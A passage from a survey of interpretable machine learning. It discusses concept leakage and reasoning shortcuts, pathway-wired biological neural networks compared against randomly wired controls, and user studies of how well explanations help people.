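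This happens because a soft value depends on how far the input lies from the concept's boundary. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a higher value for "is a 4", and $f$ can use the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the concept values geometrically, as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions that keeps some of the data's structure. No training objective has to encourage this. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries carried information in this way.

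Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. They caution that saliency methods may be unsuited to this task. But the training data could also explain the results. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from the bird's head.

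### Removing leakage, and keeping some of it

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. In the bank example, this removes the leakage but reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. Mahinpei and colleagues add that rounding may not be enough. On simple data such as handwritten digits, even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts can capture more about the data than one might expect.

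Two other remedies did poorly in their experiments. One added a spare, unnamed neuron to represent whatever the concept list lacked. When the output depended on three independent concepts and the list included only two, the spare neuron did not reliably represent the third and sometimes carried information about the other two. The other remedy forced the neurons to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

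In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) kept the rounding and tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their model adds unnamed yes/no concepts, which it can average out when a user needs an explanation in named concepts only. It also predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones. If a picture is equally likely to show fur or scales, separate predictions give a 25% chance of both, but a model that has already predicted fur can rule out scales. Havasi and colleagues report that these changes made rounded models competitive with leaky ones, with much more accurate concepts and corrections.

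They also propose a score for how complete a concept list is:

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

This measures what share of the available information about the output is in the concepts. The share is zero for the 100 applicants with steady jobs, so the bank would learn that it needs more concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a practical model therefore has to leak. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and is stored where corrections don't overwrite it. In the bank's case, one neuron would hold "steady job" and another the information about repayment, so confirming the job would do no harm. To encourage this, training adds the error that the model makes when someone has set all its concepts to their true values:

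$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=L_Y\bigl(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\bigr)$$

With only 22 concepts for the birds, an independently trained model without this leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed neurons, trained with the extra term, identified 73.3%. This larger model recognised the named concepts about as well and gained more from corrections. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted concepts were also in the top five of the model without leakage. Two models without leakage that started from different random weights had 4.45 in common.

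This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but weaker evidence that the explanations are adequate, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The difference in accuracy also means that for at least 25 of every 100 photographs, the leaky model was right and the other model was wrong. For those birds, an explanation using 22 concepts probably omits whatever led the leaky model to the right species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains no more and is less accurate. That is true, but a user who sees only the 22 concepts could easily mistake them for the full reason.

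*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) allows a concept's value to leak some information about the output, but none about other concepts. If the value for "red" also reveals whether the object is edible, nobody can tell which of the two concepts the model used.

A bank needs to measure leakage whether or not it tolerates it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted concepts are leaking. The test requires true labels for at least a sample of the data.

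### Concepts without annotators

Annotating thousands of pictures with 112 attributes is expensive. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains that CLIP and similar networks removed the need for this annotation. CLIP can score how well a photograph matches a phrase such as "striped wings", and a language model can write the list of phrases. Developers then only need to train the step that turns the scores into an output. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes, and that the method won't work for specialised concepts that CLIP can't recognise.

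Using CLIP instead of annotations also removes the evidence that a concept matches its name. A developer can use annotations to count how often "striped wings" is correct, but CLIP's scores come from another black box, and checking them requires the annotations that the method was meant to avoid.

Other versions add a bottleneck to a network that is already trained. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains one additional layer that predicts concepts, and replaces the learned $f$ with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. Two classes with the same concepts in the table always get the same score, and only concepts that differ between two classes can separate them. The paper concludes that this eliminates leakage. The argument establishes which concepts can affect a choice between two classes, but the predicted value of "striped wings"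 could still depend on something other than stripes.

Whether these models are interpretable by design depends on which model makes the decisions. If the bank replaces its old network with the new one, the concepts are part of the computation, and the last step is as readable as in any concept bottleneck. If it keeps the old network and uses the bottleneck to explain it, the bottleneck is a surrogate, and the bank has to test its faithfulness as it would for a surrogate tree. Some versions also pass the old network's activations around the bottleneck to recover accuracy, so their explanations are partial even for the new model. Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, has this kind of bypass.

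### Arranging the concepts in a hierarchy

An ordinary concept bottleneck treats its concepts as a plain list. Nothing stops it from finding a school in a picture and no building, although every school is a building. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures such contradictions by

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{\text{cases with the specific concept but not the general one}}{\text{cases with the specific concept}}$$

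One paper measures how often a model that finds a specific concept in a picture also finds the broader concept that includes it. If a model finds a school in 50 pictures and also finds a building in 40 of them, its consistency is 80%. The paper represents concepts in a curved space that suits hierarchies and takes its test pairs from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words. At the strictest setting, its model was more than twice as consistent as a model with an ordinary flat space and no concept labels. On a collection of scenes, the flat model's consistency fell as low as 8%. The comparison kept the number of active concepts equal because a model that found every concept in every picture would be perfectly consistent.

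Consistency with an axiom such as School ⊑ Building (every school is a building) is only weak evidence that a model's concepts have their intended meanings. A model that detects both a school and a building in a picture of a lake satisfies the axiom, but both detections are wrong. Enforcing the axiom doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the model gives 0.8 for school and 0.3 for building, a program can raise the second value or lower the first, but the axiom doesn't determine which is mistaken, so the correction could make the concepts more or less accurate.

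A hierarchy also does little to prevent leakage. Suppose the bank adds the axiom that everyone with a steady job has an income, and the model gives every applicant 0.99 for income. The values 0.93 and 0.97 for "steady job" both satisfy the axiom, so $f$ can still separate the two groups.

Other recent models use hierarchies that nobody curated. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) derives a tree of classes from CLIP and uses a language model to name the branches and propose concepts for them. Each decision then depends mainly on the concepts along one path, so the explanation is shorter. In *CHOQOLATE*, the hierarchy emerges from training. These designs may be easier to read than a flat list, but they are not evidence for background knowledge in the sense used here. As with concept induction, showing what a curated hierarchy contributes would require control runs with a rearranged hierarchy and with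 no hierarchy. Here, the runs would have to be compared on concept accuracy, output accuracy and leakage, even if the curated hierarchy improved consistency.

### Joining a rule to a network

If people already know how the concepts determine the output, the model doesn't have to learn $f$. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. A network learns from photographs of the two switches, each labeled only with whether the light was on.

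The network estimates the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the left and right switches are up. The rule then gives the probability that the light is on:

$$P(\text{on})=p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$$

With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.2$, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the light was on, the training error is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. The formula has a gradient, so training can adjust the network to raise this probability without labels for the switches. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and others introduced in 2018, does this for logic programs in general. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that lead to the right output.

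In a system like this, the rule is part of the computation. A training penalty for breaking the rule is easier to add to an existing network, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary error, and Stan and colleagues list that weighting among the typical pitfalls. A fuzzy-logic version replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth.

### Every light right and every switch wrong

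The network with the two switches can learn to read "up" as "down":

| Actual switches | Light | Network's reading | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, down | off | up, up | off |
| down, up | on | up, down | on |
| up, down | on | down, up | on |
| up, up | off | down, down | off |

It predicts every light correctly but gets every switch wrong. Training can't prevent this, because replacing $p_1$ and $p_2$ with $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$ in the formula swaps the two terms of the sum and leaves the total unchanged. The correct and reversed readings therefore have the same training error on every photograph, and more photographs of the same kind won't help.

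This is a reasoning shortcut. Unlike leakage, it can occur even when the concepts are strictly 0 or 1 and the rule is fixed, so that there is no hidden code for $f$ to learn. Rounding the concepts therefore does not prevent it.

The reversed reading does no harm while the network only predicts the light. It fails as soon as someone uses the concepts for anything else, such as an alarm that should sound when both switches are up. Emanuele Marconato and others give a more serious example in their 2023 analysis of reasoning shortcuts. A car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a network that confuses the two will still stop at the right times. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive into a pedestrian.

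Incomplete training data can create shortcuts that the rule would otherwise exclude. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sums, and every training pair has one even digit and one odd digit. The network could read every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower. It would then read 2 + 5 as 3 + 4 and correctly answer 7, but it would read 2 + 4 as 3 + 5 and answer 8 instead of 6.

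Marconato and others tested several ways of combining rules with networks on exclusive-or, sums of handwritten digits and pictures taken from cars. They found that networks could predict the outputs well even when their concepts were badly wrong, so the problem occurs in more than one system and outside artificial puzzles.

### Ruling out the wrong readings

For the switches, it is possible to count the readings that get every light right. Assume that the training photographs include all four positions and that the network always reads a given position in the same way:

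| Training and design | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The network looks at both switches together | 16 |
| The same, but it must keep the four positions distinct | 4 |
| It reads each switch separately | 2 |
| Separate reading, and someone labels one switch | 1 |
| Separate reading, and it must also predict the alarm | 1 |

The first figure arises because the network can read each of the four positions as either of the two positions that give the same light. This allows $2^4=16$ readings, only one of which is correct.

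A common way to keep positions distinct is to require that a second network can reconstruct the photograph from the concepts. This would help with the car, because if the first network merged pedestrians and red lights, the second could not reconstruct which of them was there. It doesn't help with the reversed switches, because the second network can reconstruct the photograph equally well when "up" and "down" are swapped.

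A second task helps if it uses the concepts differently from the first. The reversed network would sound the alarm when both switches are down, so training on the alarm would expose the reversal. The misreading network would give 12 instead of 10 as the product of 2 and 5. But a suitable second task may not exist, and someone has to know the rule for it.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, which Marconato and others found improved the concepts learned. In the last table, one labelled switch is enough only because the network reads each switch separately. If it read both together, it could read one combination of positions correctly and another in reverse, so each of the four combinations would need a label. With $k$ yes/no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten concepts, so it makes sense to label the ones that the rule leaves ambiguous.

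To find these, Marconato and others proposed in 2024 to train several networks that fit the outputs but classify the concepts differently. If half of them classify a switch as up and half as down, the average is 0.5, which indicates that the system is uncertain about the switch. This doesn't correct the classification, but it shows people which labels to collect and which concepts not to trust in the meantime.

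### How far the guarantee reaches

If a rule enters a network only as a training penalty, the network may still break it on new inputs. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* when they write that building symbolic knowledge into a network removes the need for explicit explanations, because people can be confident that the network will follow that knowledge.

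A rule built into the computation guarantees only the step from concepts to output. Suppose a bank builds in the rule "refuse anyone without an income". The model will then refuse everyone for whom it predicts "no income". If it wrongly predicts an income for 5% of the applicants who have none, it will not apply the rule to them, yet a log of its reasoning will contain no violation and a proof that the rule holds will still be valid.

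The bank can estimate the error by comparing predicted concepts with the facts for a new sample of applicants. The sample should include combinations that were rare in training, such as applicants with savings and no income, because a shortcut can go undetected on the common ones. The bank can also change the fact behind one concept, keep everything else the same, and check that only that concept's value changes. A network that reads its switches upside down would fail the first check on every photograph.

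## Networks wired from biological databases

A concept bottleneck model needs training examples labelled with concepts, and researchers can rarely label a tumour with the state of every process in its cells. But biologists have spent decades recording which genes take part in which processes. Since about 2018, researchers have used these records as wiring diagrams for neural networks. Each hidden neuron, or group of neurons, stands for a biological process, and a connection exists only where a database records a relationship. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) identified 86 papers on such networks but no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

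These networks allow an unusually direct test of background knowledge, because researchers can replace the recorded connections with random ones and retrain the network.

### From a database to a mask

A pathway is a group of genes and other molecules that act together, for example to repair damaged DNA. Reactome, a curated database of pathways, places narrow pathways within broader ones, and the Gene Ontology does much the same for biological processes. In a network built from such a hierarchy, the first hidden layer represents genes, the next represents narrow pathways, and layers nearer the output represent broader processes.

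Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, give the formula for one layer of their network, P-NET:

$$y=f\bigl((M\circ W)^{\mathsf T}x+b\bigr)$$

Here $W$ contains the weights and $M$ is the mask, which has a 1 where Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ∘ multiplies the entries in matching positions. In an invented example with four genes (rows) and two pathways (columns), this gives

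$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{M}\circ\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\-0.5&0.6\\0.4&0.7\\0.9&-0.2\end{pmatrix}}_{W}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\-0.5&0.6\\0&0.7\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If a tumour has mutations in the first, second and fourth genes, the first pathway receives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the second receives 0.6. The fourth gene contributes nothing, although $W$ contains a weight of 0.9 for it. Training can't change this, because a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the error. So a gene that the database leaves out of every pathway can't affect the output, even if it is closely related to the disease.

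*Deep GONet* applies a softer constraint by adding a term to the training error that pushes the network towards the structure of the Gene Ontology.

The mask also removes almost all of the weights. P-NET has about 71,000, while a fully connected network with the same neurons would have more than 270 million. With so few weights, a network is less able to memorise a small dataset, which could improve its predictions even if the biology in the mask were wrong.

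### DCell and P-NET

The best-known early example is DCell, which Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function*. It predicts how fast a yeast cell will grow after changes to its genes. Its neurons follow a hierarchy of 2,526 cellular subsystems. Each subsystem has 20 to 1,075 neurons because, the researchers reasoned, one neuron could not represent its state. They trained DCell on several million genotypes and report that it simulated growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. They found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

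DCell was meant to explain how a genetic change affects growth through the subsystems whose activity it alters. Ma and colleagues say that such mechanisms can be validated and that many are unexpected. The review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* adds that DCell performed about as well as an unconstrained network, and that strong outputs from a subsystem's neurons after a gene deletion suggest that the deletion affects that subsystem. This inference assumes that the neurons represent the subsystem they are named after. The wiring ensures that the neurons for DNA repair receive information only from the genes and smaller subsystems recorded under DNA repair, but it doesn't ensure that their activations measure how well the cell is repairing its DNA, and the network can't learn this from growth data alone.

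P-NET distinguishes primary prostate cancers from metastatic ones that resist treatment. Elmarakeby and colleagues wired it from 3,007 Reactome pathways, and its inputs record whether each gene is mutated, amplified or deleted. They trained it on 80% of a set of 1,013 tumours. On the test tumours, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it scored a random metastatic case higher than a random primary one 93% of the time. On two outside groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones.

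P-NET also had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of weights at every training set size, and the difference was significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours. But a fully connected network with so few weights must have far fewer neurons than P-NET, so the two networks differ in shape as well as in whether their connections follow known biology.

To explain the predictions, Elmarakeby and colleagues scored the importance of every gene and pathway with DeepLIFT, a post-hoc attribution method. Several known drivers of prostate cancer ranked highly, as did MDM4, a gene whose role in treatment resistance was less clear. They then disabled MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines, which reduced cell viability by about 50–80% over 12 days.

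This is much stronger evidence about MDM4 than agreement with the literature, but it doesn't show that P-NET needed Reactome to find the gene. High amplification of MDM4 was significantly more common in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones, so a simple count would have flagged it too.

### Replacing pathways with random links

An advantage over a fully connected network has two possible sources, which a randomly wired network of the same density can separate:

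$$\text{curated}-\text{dense}=(\text{random}-\text{dense})+(\text{curated}-\text{random})$$

The first bracket is the effect of having fewer connections, and the second is the effect of having the right ones. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* mentions an early study by Lin and others in which biologically sparse networks outperformed fully connected ones. That comparison measures only the sum of the two brackets, so it can't show how much the biology contributed.

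Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, measured the second bracket for a large part of the field. They listed 20 pathway-based models but ran only 15, because two had no usable code and three lacked the necessary data.

For the models with masks, they kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random. In the four-gene example, each pathway would still have two genes, but these could be any two. For models that turn the pathways into graphs or images, they randomised the graph's links or the genes assigned to each pathway. They trained and tested the original and randomised versions of each model on 20 random splits of that model's data.

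No curated version did significantly better overall, and three random ones did significantly better than their curated counterparts. The table shows seven of the models, with these three marked by an asterisk:

| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Curated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
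| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| BINN | Disease type, from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| DeepKEGG* | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN* | Survival time | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN* | Response to drugs | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of survival, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation it accounts for. The P-NET and BINN figures are for versions with every biological link randomised. When Caranzano and colleagues randomised only BINN's links between proteins and pathways, its accuracy was 0.958.

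Random wiring did better in three cases, but the margins are too small to conclude that biology does harm. More importantly, the curated versions had no clear advantage, even though settings such as the learning rate had been chosen for them and then reused for the random versions.

The comparison could still have missed a small benefit from curated links. PathGNN, another of the 15 models, had an AUC of 0.693 with curated links and 0.687 with random ones, but each figure varied by about 0.06 across data splits. Ten of the models were also compared with only one random wiring each. For the other five, Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 different wirings per model and found that the original random wiring had not performed unusually well.

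Some individual results also differ from the averages. MPVNN, which represents a single pathway, predicted survival for ten kinds of cancer. The random version did better on six of them, but for liver cancer the curated version had a C-index of 0.710 and the random one 0.598. This large difference may reflect the pathway's importance in liver cancer, or just the instability of a small network, since the random version was ahead by almost as much for colorectal cancer.

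Some of the models don't depend entirely on their pathways. PINNet has a second branch that connects every gene to its neurons without using the database, so it can compensate for poor wiring. This makes its identical scores weaker evidence than they seem.

Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons why the databases might not help. The databases leave out important genes, and they describe pathways as fixed, although real pathways vary in activity with disease and the state of the cell. A neuron may also come to combine several unrelated signals, in which case its name does not match what it represents.

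### Do random networks find the same genes?

A network could predict equally well with random links and still give a worse explanation. Caranzano and colleagues therefore compared the most important features in the two versions of four models:

- In DeepKEGG, 21 of the curated version's top 100 features appeared in a database of genes related to tumours, compared with 20 for the random version.
- In PINNet, genes already associated with Alzheimer's disease contributed significantly to both versions.
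- In PASNet, the two versions' rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.4.
- In BINN, the correlation was 0.56.

They conclude that the curated networks had no clear advantage in interpretability. The counts of 21 and 20 support only the narrower claim that the two lists contain about the same number of known genes, which may not be the same genes. To judge either count, one also needs to know how common known genes are among all the features. If a fifth of all DeepKEGG's features were in the tumour database, a list drawn at random would do just as well.

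Even with these correlations, the two versions often rank features differently. If the importance scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.4 means the two versions put about 64% of pairs of features in the same order, and 0.56 means about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A biologist who could test only the top ten genes might well test different ones depending on the wiring.

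This doesn't show that the curated list is better. Two copies of the curated network trained from different random weights might produce scores that differ just as much, and the correlation between those scores is the natural baseline for the figures of 0.4 and 0.56. The scores also come from post-hoc methods, which differed between models. Caranzano and colleagues used SHAP for PINNet and BINN, but for PASNet they shuffled one feature at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

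The comparison is also about inputs, whereas these networks appeal mainly because their hidden neurons have names. Caranzano and colleagues point out that they couldn't compare important pathways in PathCNN, because a "pathway" made of random genes no longer corresponds to anything biological. Similarly, the importance score of any hidden neuron wired to random genes is easy to calculate, but the neuron's old name is meaningless. If the network predicts equally well with random groups, the curated version's accuracy is no evidence that its neurons do what their names suggest.

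### Importance that comes from the wiring

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, examined the hidden neurons directly by retraining P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random initial weights. The new networks were about as accurate as the original. Many neurons kept similar importance scores, but a substantial number did not, and in two of the layers the original's most important neuron dropped to second place. For DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, the correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, which is an almost exact reversal.

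Averaging over many runs reduces this instability, but it can't remove a bias that every run shares. Suppose every gene carries a signal of 1 and every link has a weight of 0.01. A pathway with 100 genes then receives a sum of 1, and a pathway with 5 genes receives 0.05. The larger pathway will tend to look more important just because it has more genes.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias by giving P-NET artificial data in which every gene predicted the outcome perfectly. There was no reason to prefer one gene or pathway to another, yet some neurons scored much higher than others, in the same pattern from run to run. They also trained P-NET on the real tumour data with shuffled labels. Its AUC fell to about 0.5, as expected, but the importance scores were again reproducible and about as large as those from the real labels, so a neuron can score highly even in a network that has learned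 nothing about cancer. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.48.

P-NET already corrected for highly connected neurons by dividing a neuron's score by its number of connections, but only if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that this wasn't enough, because the scores depended less on a neuron's direct neighbours than on how much of the whole network could reach it.

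They proposed subtracting the scores obtained with shuffled labels from the real ones. MDM4 still had a positive score afterwards, as did AR, the androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer. The score for TP53, one of the known drivers that P-NET had ranked highly, became negative. The wiring would have produced TP53's high rank anyway, but that doesn't mean the gene is irrelevant to the disease.

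Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. The correction lowered the correlations between different cancers' importance scores from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is plausible, but subtracting noisy scores would also lower the correlations, and different cancers may in fact share some important genes.

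These checks were rare at the time. They reviewed 25 similar models and found one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and one whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

### Where the curated links helped

In some experiments, networks wired from databases do outperform randomly wired ones. Lieftinck (2025), in *From Latent to Blatant Space*, wired networks from the Gene Ontology and trained them to compress the activity of 1,000 genes into 109 numbers and then reconstruct it, using data from 9,797 tumours of 32 types. He compared them with random versions that kept the number of links at each neuron, a stricter control than preserving only the number of genes in each pathway. The Gene Ontology networks reconstructed the data more accurately in all three designs he tried.

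The task may explain the difference. To predict a single outcome, a network needs only a few informative genes, and it can usually find some in any large group. Reconstructing 1,000 genes from 109 numbers is easier when the groups contain genes whose activity rises and falls together, as genes in the same process often do. If so, groups formed automatically from correlations might work just as well, as they did in Renard and colleagues' trees of economic indicators.

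Lieftinck also found that the compressed data from the random version separated the types of cancer slightly better than the data from the Gene Ontology version, though less consistently. A third version, which could add links that the Gene Ontology doesn't record, did better than the other two at both reconstruction and separation.

In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can separate good links from bad ones. Their network, LEMBAS, simulates the signals inside a cell. They added 100 random links to its curated ones, then trained 50 such networks on each of three datasets at each of three strengths of a penalty on large weights. With a strong enough penalty, training shrank the random links more than the curated ones.

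This is evidence that the curated links contain information the network can use. It is compatible with Caranzano and colleagues' results, because a network that can ignore a few bad links when it has good ones might still find another solution when all the links are random. Nordenstorm and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a network. One of their datasets was also a favourable case, because it was artificial, generated by LEMBAS from a known set of links.

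DCell may be another example. *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018), a news release, says the virtual cell "knows" that a rearranged version isn't biologically possible, which presumably means that the rearranged version made worse predictions. DCell had several million training examples, whereas most of the 15 models that Caranzano and colleagues ran had about a thousand or fewer. A network with that much data benefits less from sparsity, so the accuracy of the links might matter more.

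### Controls for explanations

The random control matters just as much for claims about explanations. Adding an ontology usually has side effects, such as shortening the explanation, reducing the number of possible terms or grouping related features. Any of these could make an explanation easier to use or more faithful to the network, even if the ontology's contents were wrong. A random structure of the same size and density keeps most of these side effects without the knowledge, so only an advantage over that structure is evidence that the knowledge helps.

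Agreement with what biologists already know is not enough to show that a network's explanations are reliable. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* suggests that people can judge a model's reliability partly by whether its explanations are consistent with prior knowledge, but when a network is wired from that knowledge, some of the consistency is built in. A well-studied gene such as TP53 appears in many pathways, so it may score highly because of its many connections, and the score then seems to confirm its importance.

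Laboratory experiments like those on MDM4 avoid this circularity, because the cells' response doesn't depend on what Reactome contains. Researchers could test, in the same cells, the top genes from several curated networks, several randomly wired networks and a simple count of alterations. If the experiments confirmed a larger share of the genes from the curated networks, the database would have improved the explanation.

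## What studies with people show

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them, even when experiments on cells can test whether a network found the right gene. Researchers often skip tests with users. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the articles examined said that explanations serve users, although most had not tested their explanations on users.

Existing studies measure people's preferences, their understanding, their ability to predict a model's output, the quality of their decisions, or their undue reliance on the model, which means accepting its output when it is wrong. Success on one measure often does not lead to success on another.

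### A refusal explained in three ways

Rudin's case for readable models implies that people should understand them better than a black box with post-hoc explanations. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested this on 400 adults in France. The participants imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months, based on six pieces of information such as years in employment and past approvals.

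One group of 100 received no explanation. A second saw a points system, taken from a logistic regression, in which an application needs enough points to pass a threshold. For the other two groups, a small neural network had made the decision. One saw Shapley values, and the other saw counterfactuals, which state what change would have reversed the decision. The counterfactuals gave one threshold for the loan's amount and one for its duration.

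The two models were about equally accurate, and John-Mathews picked an applicant for whom both produced the same post-hoc explanation. Participants first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. They then answered two questions on each of three topics: whether a feature had counted for or against them, how to change the loan to improve their chances, and what would happen to an applicant with different property or more past approvals.

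| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Tested understanding (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Perceived ability to act (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Tested ability to act (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Perceived ability to generalise (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
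| Tested ability to generalise (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values scored best on understanding, probably because the sign of a Shapley value directly shows whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. The points system was clearly ahead on the other two tests. People who saw Shapley values felt more able to act than people with no explanation, but scored almost the same. We would expect this from the impossibility theorems, since the Shapley value for a €1,500 loan doesn't show what the network would do with a €3,500 one.

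The counterfactual group felt more able to predict other cases than the group with no explanation, but scored lower (0.56 against 0.78). John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the two features an applicant can change and away from the rest, and warns that a company could use them to manipulate people. The evidence for the lower score is fairly weak, because the p-value is 0.02 and the study made 18 such comparisons with the group that had no explanation. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from "I don't know", so the counterfactuals may have made some people more cautious without misleading them.

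Much of the points system's advantage comes from giving people more information. It covers every applicant, so participants could work out the effect of a change, while each post-hoc explanation covered only one applicant. This is a benefit of readable models, though a bank could narrow the gap by letting people change an application and run the network again. But information alone wasn't enough. The counterfactuals addressed exactly the two changes in the test of action, and people still got only about half the answers right. One correct answer was that asking for more money would improve their chances, which participants may have found hard to believe.

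These are preliminary results about one imaginary refusal. They support Rudin's position for a model with six features and show that asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

### Visible coefficients and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of readability by using models that made identical predictions. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw a black box. The model used either two or eight features, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

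In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

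The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and two of their later experiments support that explanation. When participants estimated the price before seeing the model, those who then saw the coefficients corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the readable model and the black box almost disappeared.

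This weakens the claim that people can catch a readable model's mistakes, but it concerns only one kind of mistake. Reading the coefficients could reveal a general fault, such as a model that predicts a lower price for a larger apartment. It helps less when an apartment is unlike those in the training data, because the coefficients may be sensible and the prediction still wrong. The participants were also lay people who saw a few dozen apartments at most, whereas a loan officer might use the same model for years.

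The results do not favour post-hoc explanations either, because the experiments did not include them. LIME or SHAP would also have added numbers to the screen. The size of the model mattered too. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices. Asking for a person's own judgement first and flagging unusual cases both worked, and a bank could do both with any kind of model.

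### LIME and SHAP on difficult cases

Even people who work with data for a living find post-hoc explanations hard to apply. For *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues recruited 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The participants used explanations from either LIME or SHAP to study a network that sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high prices. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had tended to rely on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate.

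Participants studied three homes with explanations and then answered questions about how the features affected the network's predictions for two new ones. The network classified the first with high confidence, while the second was near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 on the first home to 5.55 on the second, while the LIME group's scores (5.42 and 6.00) did not differ significantly. With only one home of each kind, some other difference between the two homes could explain the drop.

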